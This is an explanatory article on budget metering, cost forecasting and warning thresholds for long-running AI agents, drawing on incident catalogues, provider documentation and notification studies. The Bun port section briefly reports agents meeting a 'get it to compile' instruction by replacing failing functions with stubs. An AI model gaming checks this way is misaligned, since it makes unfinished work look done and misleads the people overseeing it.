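# Warning human supervisors before a long-running AI agent exhausts its budget, compute or time

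## What long-running agents consume and what happens when they run out

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many steps. The model receives the task as text and produces an action, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which produces the next action. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or something outside the loop stops it. A run is one continuous piece of such work, including the work of any sub-agents, which are agents that the first agent starts to do part of the task. The supervisor is the person responsible for the run, who can extend, change or stop it. Since a run can last for hours or days, the supervisor is usually busy with something else or asleep.

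A run's budget is the money, tokens, compute or time allotted to it. If the agent starts using it faster, the budget can run out while the supervisor is away. A warning is meant to make the supervisor act before that happens. Agents that work for days are new, so most research on whether people notice warnings comes from older settings such as cockpits and hospitals.

### Why cost grows as a run goes on

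Language models take in and produce text as tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Providers generally charge per token, with different prices for input and output.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the agent's software resends the task, the earlier actions and all their results. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call takes in about *nk* tokens, and a run of *N* calls takes in about *kN*(*N* + 1)/2. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the total input. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 100-step run takes in about 5 million tokens and a 200-step run about 20 million.

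Two techniques reduce the cost of resending a growing history with each request. Providers charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, because they can cache the processed form. Agent software can also replace older parts of the history with a summary, which developers call compaction. Neither helps much against a retry loop, in which a tool fails, the software adds the error message to the history, and the model produces the same call again. Each retry costs slightly more than the last because the history contains one more error message.

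### What can run out

What happens when an agent runs out of money depends on how the account is billed. With prepaid credit, the provider refuses further calls once the balance reaches zero, and the run stops at whatever step it had reached. With an account billed in arrears, calls can keep succeeding after the agent exceeds its budget, and the overrun appears later as an unexpected bill. Preventing this requires a hard cap, a limit at which software blocks further consumption without waiting for a person.

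A token budget differs from a money budget, though people often treat them as the same. A million tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model and how much of the input came from the cache.

Provider quotas limit how many requests or tokens an account may use per minute, per day or over some other period. When a run reaches its quota, the provider refuses further requests until the next period begins, even if the run has money left. The quota often covers the whole account, so an agent that uses it up can also block requests from a company's other systems.

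Rented compute is the machine on which the agent's tools run. When the rental ends or the disk fills up, the work stops, and files that nobody has copied elsewhere may be lost. An agent can also run out of time, either because the platform limits how long a job can run or because a deadline passes after which nobody wants the result. Time passes even when the agent is idle, including while it waits for its supervisor to answer.

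The context window is the largest amount of text a model can process in one call, and spending more money does not enlarge it. When the agent's history exceeds the window, either the provider refuses the call or the agent's software cuts or summarises the older part. If the software shortens the history, the agent may continue without an instruction it received on the first day.

The harm a stop does depends on where the run was at the time. A checkpoint, a saved state from which a stopped run can continue, limits how much work is lost inside the run, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken outside it. An agent that stops after sending 300 of 500 invoices leaves 200 unsent, and if it restarts from a checkpoint made at invoice 250, fifty customers may get a second copy.

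Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers in its design guidance page *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* to set a maximum duration, a token budget, a memory allocation and the conditions that end the run before they deploy a long-running agent. It also advises that a parent agent pass its remaining budget to every agent it starts, because otherwise the limit stops working once the parent delegates a task. AWS rates the risk of not following this guidance as high but gives no measurements to support the rating.

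### Runs that last for days

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, gives an idea of how large agent runs had become by 2026. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig, and its creator wanted them in Rust. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that about 50 automated workflows did the work over 11 days in May, using up to about 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reason to present the project well, but his figures are unusually complete.

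Before the merge, the workflows consumed 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and 72 billion tokens of cached input, and produced 690 million tokens of output. They took in about 113 tokens for each token they wrote, and 92% of the input came from the cache. Sumner estimates that this would cost around $165,000 at list prices, an average of $625 an hour, though the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that people who work at Anthropic do not pay for their tokens.

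The work continued overnight, with 944 commits (saved changes to the code) between midnight and 05:00 on 6 May, according to Sumner's hourly chart. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude edit the loops when something went wrong, so the port is not an example of an unwatched run. But he was one engineer supervising 64 agents, which at peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

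Tracking spending would not have revealed some of the problems. At one stage, the agents followed the instruction to get the code to compile by replacing the failing functions with stubs, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop them. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times, even after Sumner had limited the test processes' memory and processor time.

Other operators watch their agents less closely. Churchill (2026) writes in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* that his company, Workloft, runs a fleet of agents unattended for days at a time. Workloft is a vendor describing its own practice, and Churchill gives no figures on how often those runs go wrong.

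### The public record of overruns

Nobody seems to have measured what share of runs overspend, but *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to April 2026. Khan is an independent researcher, and the paper also presents his own software library for keeping agents within budget, so the catalogue also serves as an argument for his tool. He openly acknowledges the catalogue's limits.

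He began with popular open-source GitHub projects for building or running agents and kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or already had a fault report about overspending. He then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", which produced 167 candidates, and kept 110. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. The other 47 are maintainers' admissions that a budget control was missing or broken (28), requests for such a control (14) and borderline cases (5).

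A second person then labelled the entries without seeing the first person's labels. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (this measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the count of 63 confirmed incidents is less certain than one might infer from the kappa, which was calculated on different labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. Separating the confirmed incidents from the other 47 entries was a separate, coarser judgement, and Khan warns that the number depends on where one draws the line.

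His counts of mechanisms cover all 110 entries:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of cost | 22 |
| Growth of the context | 13 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 |
| No budget control in the software | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 |

The ranking is rough because the two raters agreed only moderately on which mechanism an entry belonged to (kappa 0.44). They identified poor visibility of cost most reliably. That category also matters most for warnings, since unmetered spending cannot trigger one. The delegation entries include parallel agents that miscount a shared budget.

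One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 (2,000 euros), which is most of the total. Another user lost $235 in four days to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in what Khan classifies as a compaction loop.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. Khan picked projects partly because they had overruns to report, and he had no count of the runs that went well, so a rate can't be calculated. The data also excludes closed commercial products and any incident that a company kept private. These gaps limit what one can conclude from the $2,150 figure, since a firm that loses far more may well complain to its provider and never write a public fault report.

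Khan also checked a second group of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget-related search words, and found candidate reports in 12 of them, so the problem is not limited to his first 21 projects. However, this check counted projects rather than runs, and only one person classified the reports. The number of entries per year rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people building agents grew too, and Khan declines to call the rise an acceleration.

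He found no case in which anything prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This doesn't show that prevention is rare, because nobody has a reason to file a report about a prevented overrun.

### The accounting agent

A much bigger loss became public in September 2026. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on field observations by Google Cloud's security consultants. An accounting agent fell into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

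Churchill, citing the same report, adds that the agent worked for a financial-services company, encountered a corrupted empty value in a ledger, and kept trying to correct the record after a formatting tool had failed. The company is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check Mandiant's account.

The figures are consistent with each other. They work out to a little over $3 a call and at least four calls a second. An agent that waited for each answer before making its next call could hardly keep up that pace with large model requests, so presumably many calls ran at once, or some went to another paid service.

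Theft can produce a similar bill. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's researchers describe an intruder who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. On a spending chart this may look just like an agent's own overrun, but stopping the agent won't end the charges while the thief still has a working key.

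Churchill concludes from the accounting case that spending alerts are not a control, since the run is over by the time one arrives, and that only a hard cap would have helped. He is probably right about that case, because a $1,200 budget lasts less than 90 seconds at $50,000 an hour. But the Claude Code user was losing about $2.45 an hour, and a message at almost any time in those four days could have saved some of the money. Warnings to people are useful when spending is closer to this slower rate, because someone has time to wake up and act.

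### From the meter to the supervisor

In a hypothetical case between those two speeds, a run starts on Friday at 18:00 with a budget of $1,200 and a planned rate of $25 an hour, so the money should last 48 hours, until Sunday at 18:00. By 02:00 on Saturday the run has spent $200, as planned. Then a retry loop raises the rate to $100 an hour. At that rate, the remaining $1,000 runs out in ten hours, on Saturday at 12:00, which is 30 hours early. If the account pays in arrears and has no hard cap, the loop can continue past noon and bring the total to $5,700 by 09:00 on Monday.

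Seven things have to happen for a warning to rescue this run. A meter has to record the spending soon after it occurs. A forecast has to divide the remaining budget by the burn rate, the speed of consumption, to give the time to exhaustion. Here that is $1,000 divided by $100 an hour, or ten hours. The forecast or the spending then has to cross a threshold, the condition that triggers the warning, early enough to leave a useful lead time, which is the time between sending the warning and running out of money. A signal has to go out through some channel, such as a banner on a screen, a sound or a phone call. The supervisor has to notice it, which at two in the morning may mean waking up. They have to use the information in the warning to decide whether to add money, repair the loop or stop the run. To carry out that decision, they need a device within reach, a working login and permission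 to change the run.

A failure at any one of these seven points is enough to keep a warning from leading to action. If each point worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, about 70% of warnings would lead to action. The failures probably aren't independent, since a supervisor on a flight without a connection can neither receive the signal nor stop the run.

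## Measuring what has been spent and forecasting what remains

A budget warning can draw on three sources. Software that relays the agent's calls can add up their cost as they happen. The provider's billing system also reports the charges, but often hours later. Of the three, only the agent can estimate how much more the task will take.

### A counter in the path of each call

Each response from the provider includes the number of tokens the call used, so the agent's software can price the call as soon as it ends. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, list four prices for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5: fresh input, output, writing input into the cache and reading it back. The cost of call *i* is then

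*c*ᵢ = *p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + *p*₃*n*₃ + *p*₄*n*₄

where each *n* is the number of tokens of one kind and each *p* is the price of that kind. The cumulative cost after *k* calls is *C*ₖ = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ.

The type of token that contributes most to the cost depends on the model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost in 2,700 runs with Kimi K3. Bai and colleagues found that, with Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest part of the cost at every stage of the work.

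Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for its agent tools, describes a working counter that lets a developer cap a run's money, tokens or working time. All the sub-agents share one cap, since ten sub-agents with separate caps could use ten times as much. The software checks the limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by the turn in progress. The time limit counts only the time the agents spend working. This suits a session that sits idle while someone reads, but a run with a fixed deadline needs a separate clock.

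The counter also adds nothing to the total for a model with no listed price, such as one on a company's own servers. Docker's software marks the total as incomplete in this case and lets the developer enter a price by hand. Any counter can only be as accurate as the usage the provider reports, and Khan notes that a response cancelled halfway may arrive without its final usage figures.

### How late billing alerts arrive

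AWS updates the figures in AWS Budgets, its tool for tracking spending and sending alerts, up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Charges also take time to appear after a customer uses a service, so AWS warns that customers may spend past their threshold before the alert goes out.

Suppose the supervisor of the Friday run had set an alert at 80% of the $1,200 budget. With the loop running at $100 an hour, spending reaches $960 at 09:36 on Saturday. A counter in the path of the calls could send the alert then, with 2 hours and 24 minutes left. With a 12-hour update interval, the alert could arrive as late as 21:36, more than nine hours after the money ran out. Without a hard cap, the run would have spent $2,160 by then. Any delay before the charge appears would make the alert even later.

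Other providers document different intervals. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) gives an interval of one hour for both budget figures and alerts, so the alert in the same example would arrive by 10:36. Google Cloud emails customers when spending passes 50% and 80% of a spend cap, and past 100% it pauses the chosen services until someone lifts the cap manually. Those emails are less useful when the cost data are out of date. Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*, documentation from a vendor that collects billing data, says that Google's billing exports usually update several times a day and Microsoft Azure's once a day. These exports are detailed records that customers download, and alerts may follow a different schedule.

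Two other limits make the AWS alerts a poor fit for short runs. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period for each threshold, so a supervisor who misses the email doesn't get another. It can also send alerts on forecast spending, but only after about five weeks of usage data, which is too late for a weekend run on a new account.

Billing data are still worth having because they are more complete. The intruder with stolen keys in the previous section didn't go through the victim's agent software, so a counter there would have missed the spending. Regularly comparing the counter with the bill would also expose a missing price. The bill is worse at showing which run spent the money. Khan points out that the session caps in Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, cannot give each agent within a session its own budget or add up spending across several providers.

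### Reserving the cost before the call

A counter that adds the cost after each call can't prevent the call that exceeds the budget. Khan's software library therefore sets aside a deliberately high estimate of the cost before each call, and blocks the call if the balance is less than the estimate. When the response arrives, the library returns the difference between the estimate and the charge the provider reports to the balance.

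The estimate has to cover the whole request plus the longest response the settings allow. Khan's default method estimates the token count from the text's length in bytes. For Anthropic's models it doubles the result, because the plain estimate fell short by a factor of up to 1.88 in his tests. This is safe but wasteful, since across 5,190 calls the library reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times.

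Over-reservation matters most near the end of a budget. If a run has $10 left and the next call will cost $3, the run can reserve 2.5 times the cost ($7.50), but a reservation of 6.2 times ($18.60) exceeds the balance and stops the run with the $10 unspent. An adaptive version of the estimator lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the cost. Counting the tokens exactly brings it close to 1.0 but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

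Reasoning models make the estimate harder because they generate text before the visible answer, and the provider charges for that text even if the customer can't see it. According to Khan, the usual limit on response length doesn't cap these hidden tokens, and first attempts at reserving budget for them have been off by a factor of ten. He recommends using the provider's reasoning-effort settings as the main control and reservations as a backup. Hidden tokens are a less serious problem for warnings than for hard caps, because the counter still records the reported charge once the call returns.

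If the software crashes after sending a call and before receiving the response, it can't determine whether the provider did the work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that records such a call as unresolved and doesn't resend it blindly. If the provider offers a way to look up receipts, the software can check what happened. Until a person or the software has checked, it is presumably safer to keep the money reserved in the budget, since the charge may still appear on the bill.

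### When parallel agents share a counter

A shared counter can be wrong even if every price in it is right. Suppose two sub-agents share a balance of $5 and each is about to make a $4 call. If both read the balance before either subtracts anything, both calls seem to fit, and the run spends $8. If each then writes back its own result of $1, the counter shows $1 left when the run is $3 over budget, and a warning based on that counter will be late.

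Khan reproduced this race in Python. When the agents read and updated the counter without coordination, they overspent in 30 of 30 trials. He also tried three safer designs, including a counter with a lock, and none overspent in any of its 30 trials. A lock makes the check and the subtraction a single step that only one agent at a time can perform. Khan built the test to trigger the race, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice, but his catalogue of overruns includes real cases.

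Khan's own Rust library prevents the mistake by having the compiler reject a program in which an agent keeps using a budget after handing it to a sub-agent, so a developer can't forget the precaution. A correctly written lock also prevents it. Neither works by itself for agents on separate machines, which need a shared service that hands out portions of the budget.

### From spending to time left

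Let *B* be the budget and *r* the burn rate. The remaining budget is *B* − *C*ₖ, and the time to exhaustion is

*H* = (*B* − *C*ₖ) / *r*

At 02:00 on Saturday, the Friday run has $1,000 left, which would last 40 hours at the old rate of $25 an hour but only ten at the new rate of $100.

The meter can't show the new rate at 02:00, however, because the loop has only just begun. A burn rate is always an average over some period, and the choice of period changes the forecast a great deal:

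| Time on Saturday | Spent | Forecast from the average since Friday | Forecast from the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | $200 | Sunday 18:00 | Sunday 18:00 |
| 03:00 | $300 | Sunday 06:00 | Saturday 12:00 |
| 06:00 | $600 | Saturday 18:00 | Saturday 12:00 |
| 10:00 | $1,000 | Saturday 13:12 | Saturday 12:00 |

An hour into the loop, a forecast based on average spending since Friday puts the end of the budget 18 hours too late, because it averages one expensive hour with eight quiet ones. A forecast based on the last hour alone is correct. Nobody can calculate an hourly rate from billing data that arrive only every 8 to 12 hours.

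A spending rate measured over a very short period can also mislead supervisors. Bai and colleagues traced one run step by step and found that its cost jumped whenever the agent added new material to its history, for example by opening files or running tests. A rate based on the last two minutes would jump too, so a supervisor might get a warning just because the agent had opened a large file.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but each step costs more as the agent's history grows. If a run's total cost grows with the square of elapsed time and will exhaust the budget at hour 10, the run has used a quarter of its budget by hour 5. At that point, a forecast from the average rate so far puts exhaustion at hour 20, and one from the current rate puts it at hour 12.5, so both are too late. Caching and compaction make real growth slower than this, so the error should usually be smaller.

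### How much the same task can vary

Time to exhaustion shows how long the money will last, but the supervisor also needs to know whether the task will be finished by then. If the whole task ends up costing *C*_T, the remaining cost after *k* calls is

*R*ₖ = *C*_T − *C*ₖ

and the run needs more money if *R*ₖ is larger than *B* − *C*ₖ. A meter can supply everything here except *C*_T, which nobody knows until the task is over.

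Past runs are only a rough guide to how much a new run will use. Bai and colleagues tested agents built on eight models on 500 real programming problems from a test set called SWE-bench Verified, running each model four times on each problem. In extreme cases, total tokens differed by a factor of 30 between runs on the same problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

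Smékal tested far fewer tasks from the same set, only five, but ran each one more often, with 15 repeats per setting. The typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34 (the geometric standard deviation). If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs fall within that factor of the median, and the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The two studies therefore agree fairly well.

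If the cost of a longer run varied by the same factor, a task that typically costs $900 would exceed $1,200 about one time in six even with nothing wrong. That is a big extrapolation, since Smékal's tasks had median costs between $0.11 and $1.16. Within that range, he found that the spread in dollars grew roughly in proportion to the average cost.

A task's apparent difficulty doesn't help much in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer, and found a modest rank correlation of 0.32. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

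Running the task once beforehand gives a better forecast. Smékal used results from four tasks to predict the cost of the fifth under various instructions and settings. The median error was 161% without a trial run of the new task and 36% after a single run at the lowest reasoning setting, which cost $0.11. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to be large enough in 90% of settings. Because the trial is a complete run of the task, this method suits jobs that a company repeats every night but doesn't help with a one-time job like the Bun port.

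High spending is a warning sign, but not a reliable one. Bai and colleagues found that the expensive runs on a given problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and that accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate cost. Smékal, however, repeated 112 runs that had hit a 60-turn limit, this time allowing 120 turns, and 108 of them finished successfully. A supervisor who stops every run that reaches its limit will therefore sometimes discard work that was nearly done.

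### What agents predict about their own costs

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their token use before starting a task, and let them look through the code first. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

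An agent might forecast its remaining usage more accurately once it is under way and can see how the work is going. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by replaying recorded runs. They first let an agent do a task without enforcing a budget and recorded how much each turn used. Then, for every turn except the last, they gave the same model the history up to that point and the usage so far, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on the remaining usage. The model could also answer that finishing within the budget was impossible. Asking during the original run would have mixed the tokens used for estimating with those used for the task.

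The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, which requires several searches to answer a question, with 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns per programming problem
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor with limits on money, time and storage space, based on sales data from a real company

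Lin and colleagues recorded 128 runs per model in each environment, except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64. On successful runs, they compared each estimated range, from *L* to *H*, with *R*, the amount the run went on to use. A range that contained *R* scored 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*, with a minimum of zero, and a range that missed it scored zero. A model therefore could not do well by giving an enormous range.

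Most ranges did not contain the true cost. On SWE-bench, the share that did ran from 6.5% for Qwen3 to 44.3% for GPT-5.2, and the highest share overall was 50.2%, for Gemini on Warehouse. Being good at the task didn't guarantee good estimates. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most problems (75.8%), but its ranges were right 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet's.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models also underestimated how much the rest of a run would use more often than they overestimated it. Their estimates changed as a run went on but didn't reliably improve. Gemini became much better at predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed after seeing part of it, while Qwen3's predictions on SWE-bench got worse.

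The most worrying result for early warning is that, after 60% of the budget was gone, the models still rated the runs that ultimately failed as feasible more than 70% of the time. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In the Friday example, 60% of the budget is gone at 07:12 on Saturday and 80% at 09:36, so an agent that behaved this way would typically raise the alarm no sooner than a simple alert set at 80% of the budget.

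### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

Lin and colleagues nevertheless found a use for the estimates. They calculated that automatically stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings can be this large despite late recognition because the rule acts on a single "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later.

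The totals hide large differences between the environments. A false abort here is an "impossible" during a run that would have succeeded:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False aborts, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Of the 562 false aborts, 545 came from Warehouse, where the rate may be higher than reported. Lin and colleagues describe the rate as a share of the estimates made during successful runs. But for most models they divide by 1,280, the total number of estimates from all 128 runs at ten per run, and half of those runs failed by design. If only estimates from successful runs should count, GPT-5.2's false-abort rate on Warehouse is about 28% instead of 13.8%.

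The SWE-bench result is the most relevant to coding agents and the most encouraging, with no false aborts for any model. But it rests on few runs. Gemini, which had the largest savings there, had 20 failed runs, and the rule stopped 12 of them.

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with simple extrapolation, though only on Warehouse. The extrapolation takes the average cost per turn so far, multiplies it by the total number of turns *T*, and subtracts what the run has already spent:

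*R* = (*C*ₖ/*k*) × *T* − *C*ₖ

For storage space, the agents were usually more accurate than the extrapolation, especially early in the run. For money, the results were mixed, and the extrapolation was often as accurate. The extrapolation had the advantage of knowing *T*, the total number of turns, because Warehouse runs for a fixed number. It would be harder to calculate for a programming task, since nobody knows in advance how many turns the task will take.

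Training can improve the estimates. After fine-tuning on Sokoban, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at predicting whether a run could still succeed. Estimating how much a run would use remained difficult, and even with further training only 47% of the model's ranges contained the true amount. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved between Sokoban and Search-R1, so a company would probably have to train an estimator on its own kind of work.

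All of this evidence comes from short tasks, some with budgets of a few thousand tokens, and from models with reasoning set low or switched off. Whether estimates get better or worse over a run of several days is an open question.

### Using the estimate alongside the meter

The agent can estimate the remaining cost of the job, which a meter can't show. At 04:00 on Saturday, the meter on the Friday run shows $800 left and eight hours until the budget runs out. The reading would be the same whether the job needed another $100 or another $3,000. If the agent then estimates that the job can't finish within the budget, software can wake the supervisor immediately, well before spending alone would justify it.

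Because the estimates tend to be too low, they should only be used to send a warning earlier. If the agent answers at 09:00 that it needs just $50 more, the meter's warning should still go out on schedule. If the agent answers "impossible", it also seems better to contact a person than to stop the run. When that answer is wrong, contacting someone only interrupts them, whereas stopping automatically throws away a job that would have succeeded.

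The model's own estimate can't replace a meter that adds up the price of each call, even if the estimate becomes more accurate. It comes from the same model whose mistakes may be causing the overspending, and an agent stuck in a loop may never reach the point where the software prompts it for an estimate. Producing an estimate also uses tokens, while the meter takes almost no computation and works the same way whether or not the agent is making progress.

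## Setting the threshold from the time a person needs

A meter and a forecast can show when the money will run out, but whether a warning helps also depends on how long the supervisor takes to respond. Many budget alerts don't account for that time. An alert at 80% of a $1,200 budget leaves $240, which can last nine hours on one run and a few minutes on another.

### The lead-time rule

Suppose spending crosses a threshold when the time to exhaustion is *H*. The meter takes a time *d* to register the spending and send the warning. The supervisor then takes *t*₁ to notice it, *t*₂ to decide what to do and *t*₃ to do it. The decision takes effect in time only if the money lasts longer than these four delays together. Adding a margin *m*, in case the forecast is wrong, gives the rule

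*H* > *d* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *m*

Spending has to cross the threshold while this inequality still holds. The balance at that moment must therefore be more than *rS*, where *r* is the burn rate and *S* is the sum on the right.

The margin matters because the burn rate can rise after the warning. A supervisor warned with $900 left has nine hours if the run keeps spending $100 an hour, but only six if the rate rises to $150.

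Engineers use nearly the same calculation for alarms in chemical plants. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value, such as a vessel's pressure limit, by how fast the pressure is rising. The result is the process safety time, within which the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. For safety alarms, the paper uses a minimum response time of 20 to 30 minutes from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems.

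Akintoye and Harrow tested three alarms on a simulated column for recovering xylene. The pressure alarm went off at 0.9 bar, far below the column's limit of 5.3 bar, but the pressure rose so fast that the operator had much less than 20 minutes to respond. The temperature and liquid-level alarms had the same problem. They concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a safety layer that relies on an operator.

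### How long people take to notice

The 20 to 30 minutes apply to an operator at a control panel. The consultancy exida assumes in *Saved by the Bell* (2009) that such an operator responds successfully 90% of the time. That figure holds only if the signs of trouble are clear, the operator is trained and has more than 20 minutes to act, and someone is always monitoring the process, with relief for breaks. It is a rule of thumb, because engineers can estimate human performance but can't calculate it (International Society of Automation, 2016).

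The supervisor of an overnight run isn't watching a panel, so *t*₁ is probably the longest of the human delays. Data on phone notifications give some idea of its size. Pielot, Church and de Oliveira (2014), in *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications*, logged 6,854 notifications on the phones of 15 Android users over one week in 2013. They counted a notification as viewed when its recipient opened the list of pending notifications or the app that sent it.

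| Type | Median time to view, weekday | Median time to view, weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6.6 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Social networks | 3.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

Weekend email was the slowest, with a median of 27.7 minutes, and was the exception to the finding that people viewed most notifications within an hour. This is a problem for budget alerts, which often go out by email.

The true delays may have been shorter, because someone who read an email on a computer could leave the phone's notification unopened. But few notifications arrived at night, so the medians mostly describe people who were awake. Pielot and colleagues also discarded data from 12 of the 27 people who started, because those 12 hadn't met the study's requirements, which included keeping a daily diary. The remaining 15 may have been unusually conscientious.

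Other phone studies also suggest caution. In *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018), 278 people received a median of 56 notifications a day, so a budget warning would be one among dozens. *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (2022) covered 27 people over five weeks and found that response time was related to the app a person was using. Chang (2019) cites an earlier study whose participants reported missing about 15% of alerts when their phones were silent.

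### Why the median is the wrong number

A threshold that allowed exactly the median time of 27.7 minutes for noticing a weekend email would fail about half the time, because half of all responses take longer. This would be true even if deciding and acting took no time.

The average response time isn't much better than the median when a few responses are very slow. If a supervisor notices nine warnings out of ten after five minutes and sleeps through the tenth for seven hours, the median is five minutes and the average is about 47. A threshold based on either number leaves too little time to respond when a warning arrives while the supervisor is asleep at night, when nobody else is likely to notice the problem.

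If the threshold allows for the 95th percentile of response times, one warning in 20 will come too late. Pielot and colleagues give medians but no 95th percentile. A company with engineers on call can get that figure from its own paging records, which normally show when each page went out and when someone acknowledged it. It should analyze night-time pages separately, because combining them with daytime pages would hide the slow responses at night.

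If the delays in noticing, deciding and acting are independent, adding their 95th percentiles usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total response time, because the slowest cases rarely coincide. They may well coincide at night, when a supervisor who was asleep could be slow both to notice the warning and to understand the problem. Timing the whole response, from the warning to the completed action, avoids guessing how the delays combine.

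If the supervisor of the Friday run may take eight hours to notice a warning sent at night, 20 minutes to decide and ten minutes to act, a 30-minute margin brings *S* to nine hours, given a counter with almost no delay. A phone call that reliably woke the supervisor would reduce the eight hours to minutes, so a much later threshold would be safe.

### Three triggers on the Friday run

To leave nine hours, the warning must go out while at least $225 of the budget remains if the run is spending the planned $25 an hour, or at least $900 if it is spending the loop's $100 an hour. The run reaches those points after spending 81% and 25% of its budget, respectively. An 80% alert is therefore about right for a run on plan but far too late for one in a loop.

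A warning can be triggered by time or burn rate instead of a fixed percentage. A time trigger goes off when the time left before the budget runs out falls to a set length, here nine hours. A burn-rate trigger goes off when spending reaches a set rate, here $75 an hour, three times the planned rate. Both need a measured spending rate, which this example averages over the last hour.

The loop starts at 02:00 on Saturday. If *x* is the number of hours since then, the one-hour average during the first hour is

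25(1 − *x*) + 100*x*

This reaches $75 when *x* is two thirds, so the burn-rate trigger goes off at 02:40. The time trigger goes off at 03:00, when the run has $900 left and the average has reached $100.

The three triggers perform differently at other speeds. The lead time is in brackets:

| Spending | Money runs out | 80% of budget spent | Nine hours left | Three times the planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
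| $100 an hour from Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 12:00 | 09:36 (2 h 24 min) | 03:00 (9 h) | 02:40 (9 h 20 min) |
| $60 an hour from Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 18:40 | 14:40 (4 h) | 09:40 (9 h) | never |
| $1,000 an hour from Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 03:00 | 02:46 (14 min) | 02:05 (55 min) | 02:03 (57 min) |
| $25 an hour, as planned | Sunday 18:00 | Sunday 08:24 (9 h 36 min) | Sunday 09:00 (9 h) | never |

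The burn-rate trigger misses the $60 run, which runs out of money almost a day early. It also doesn't account for the balance, so it treats a fast run with $1,000 left the same as one with $50 left. The time trigger handles both cases, but it goes off on Sunday morning during a healthy run that may be about to finish. Supervisors who often get such warnings may learn to ignore them.

The burn-rate trigger is much more useful than the table suggests when a run has a lot of money left. If the same loop began with $5,000 left, it would take 50 hours to spend it. The burn-rate trigger would still go off after 40 minutes, but the time trigger wouldn't go off until 41 hours had passed and the loop had cost $4,100. Using both triggers covers loops that waste money long before the budget is in danger, as well as slower overspending.

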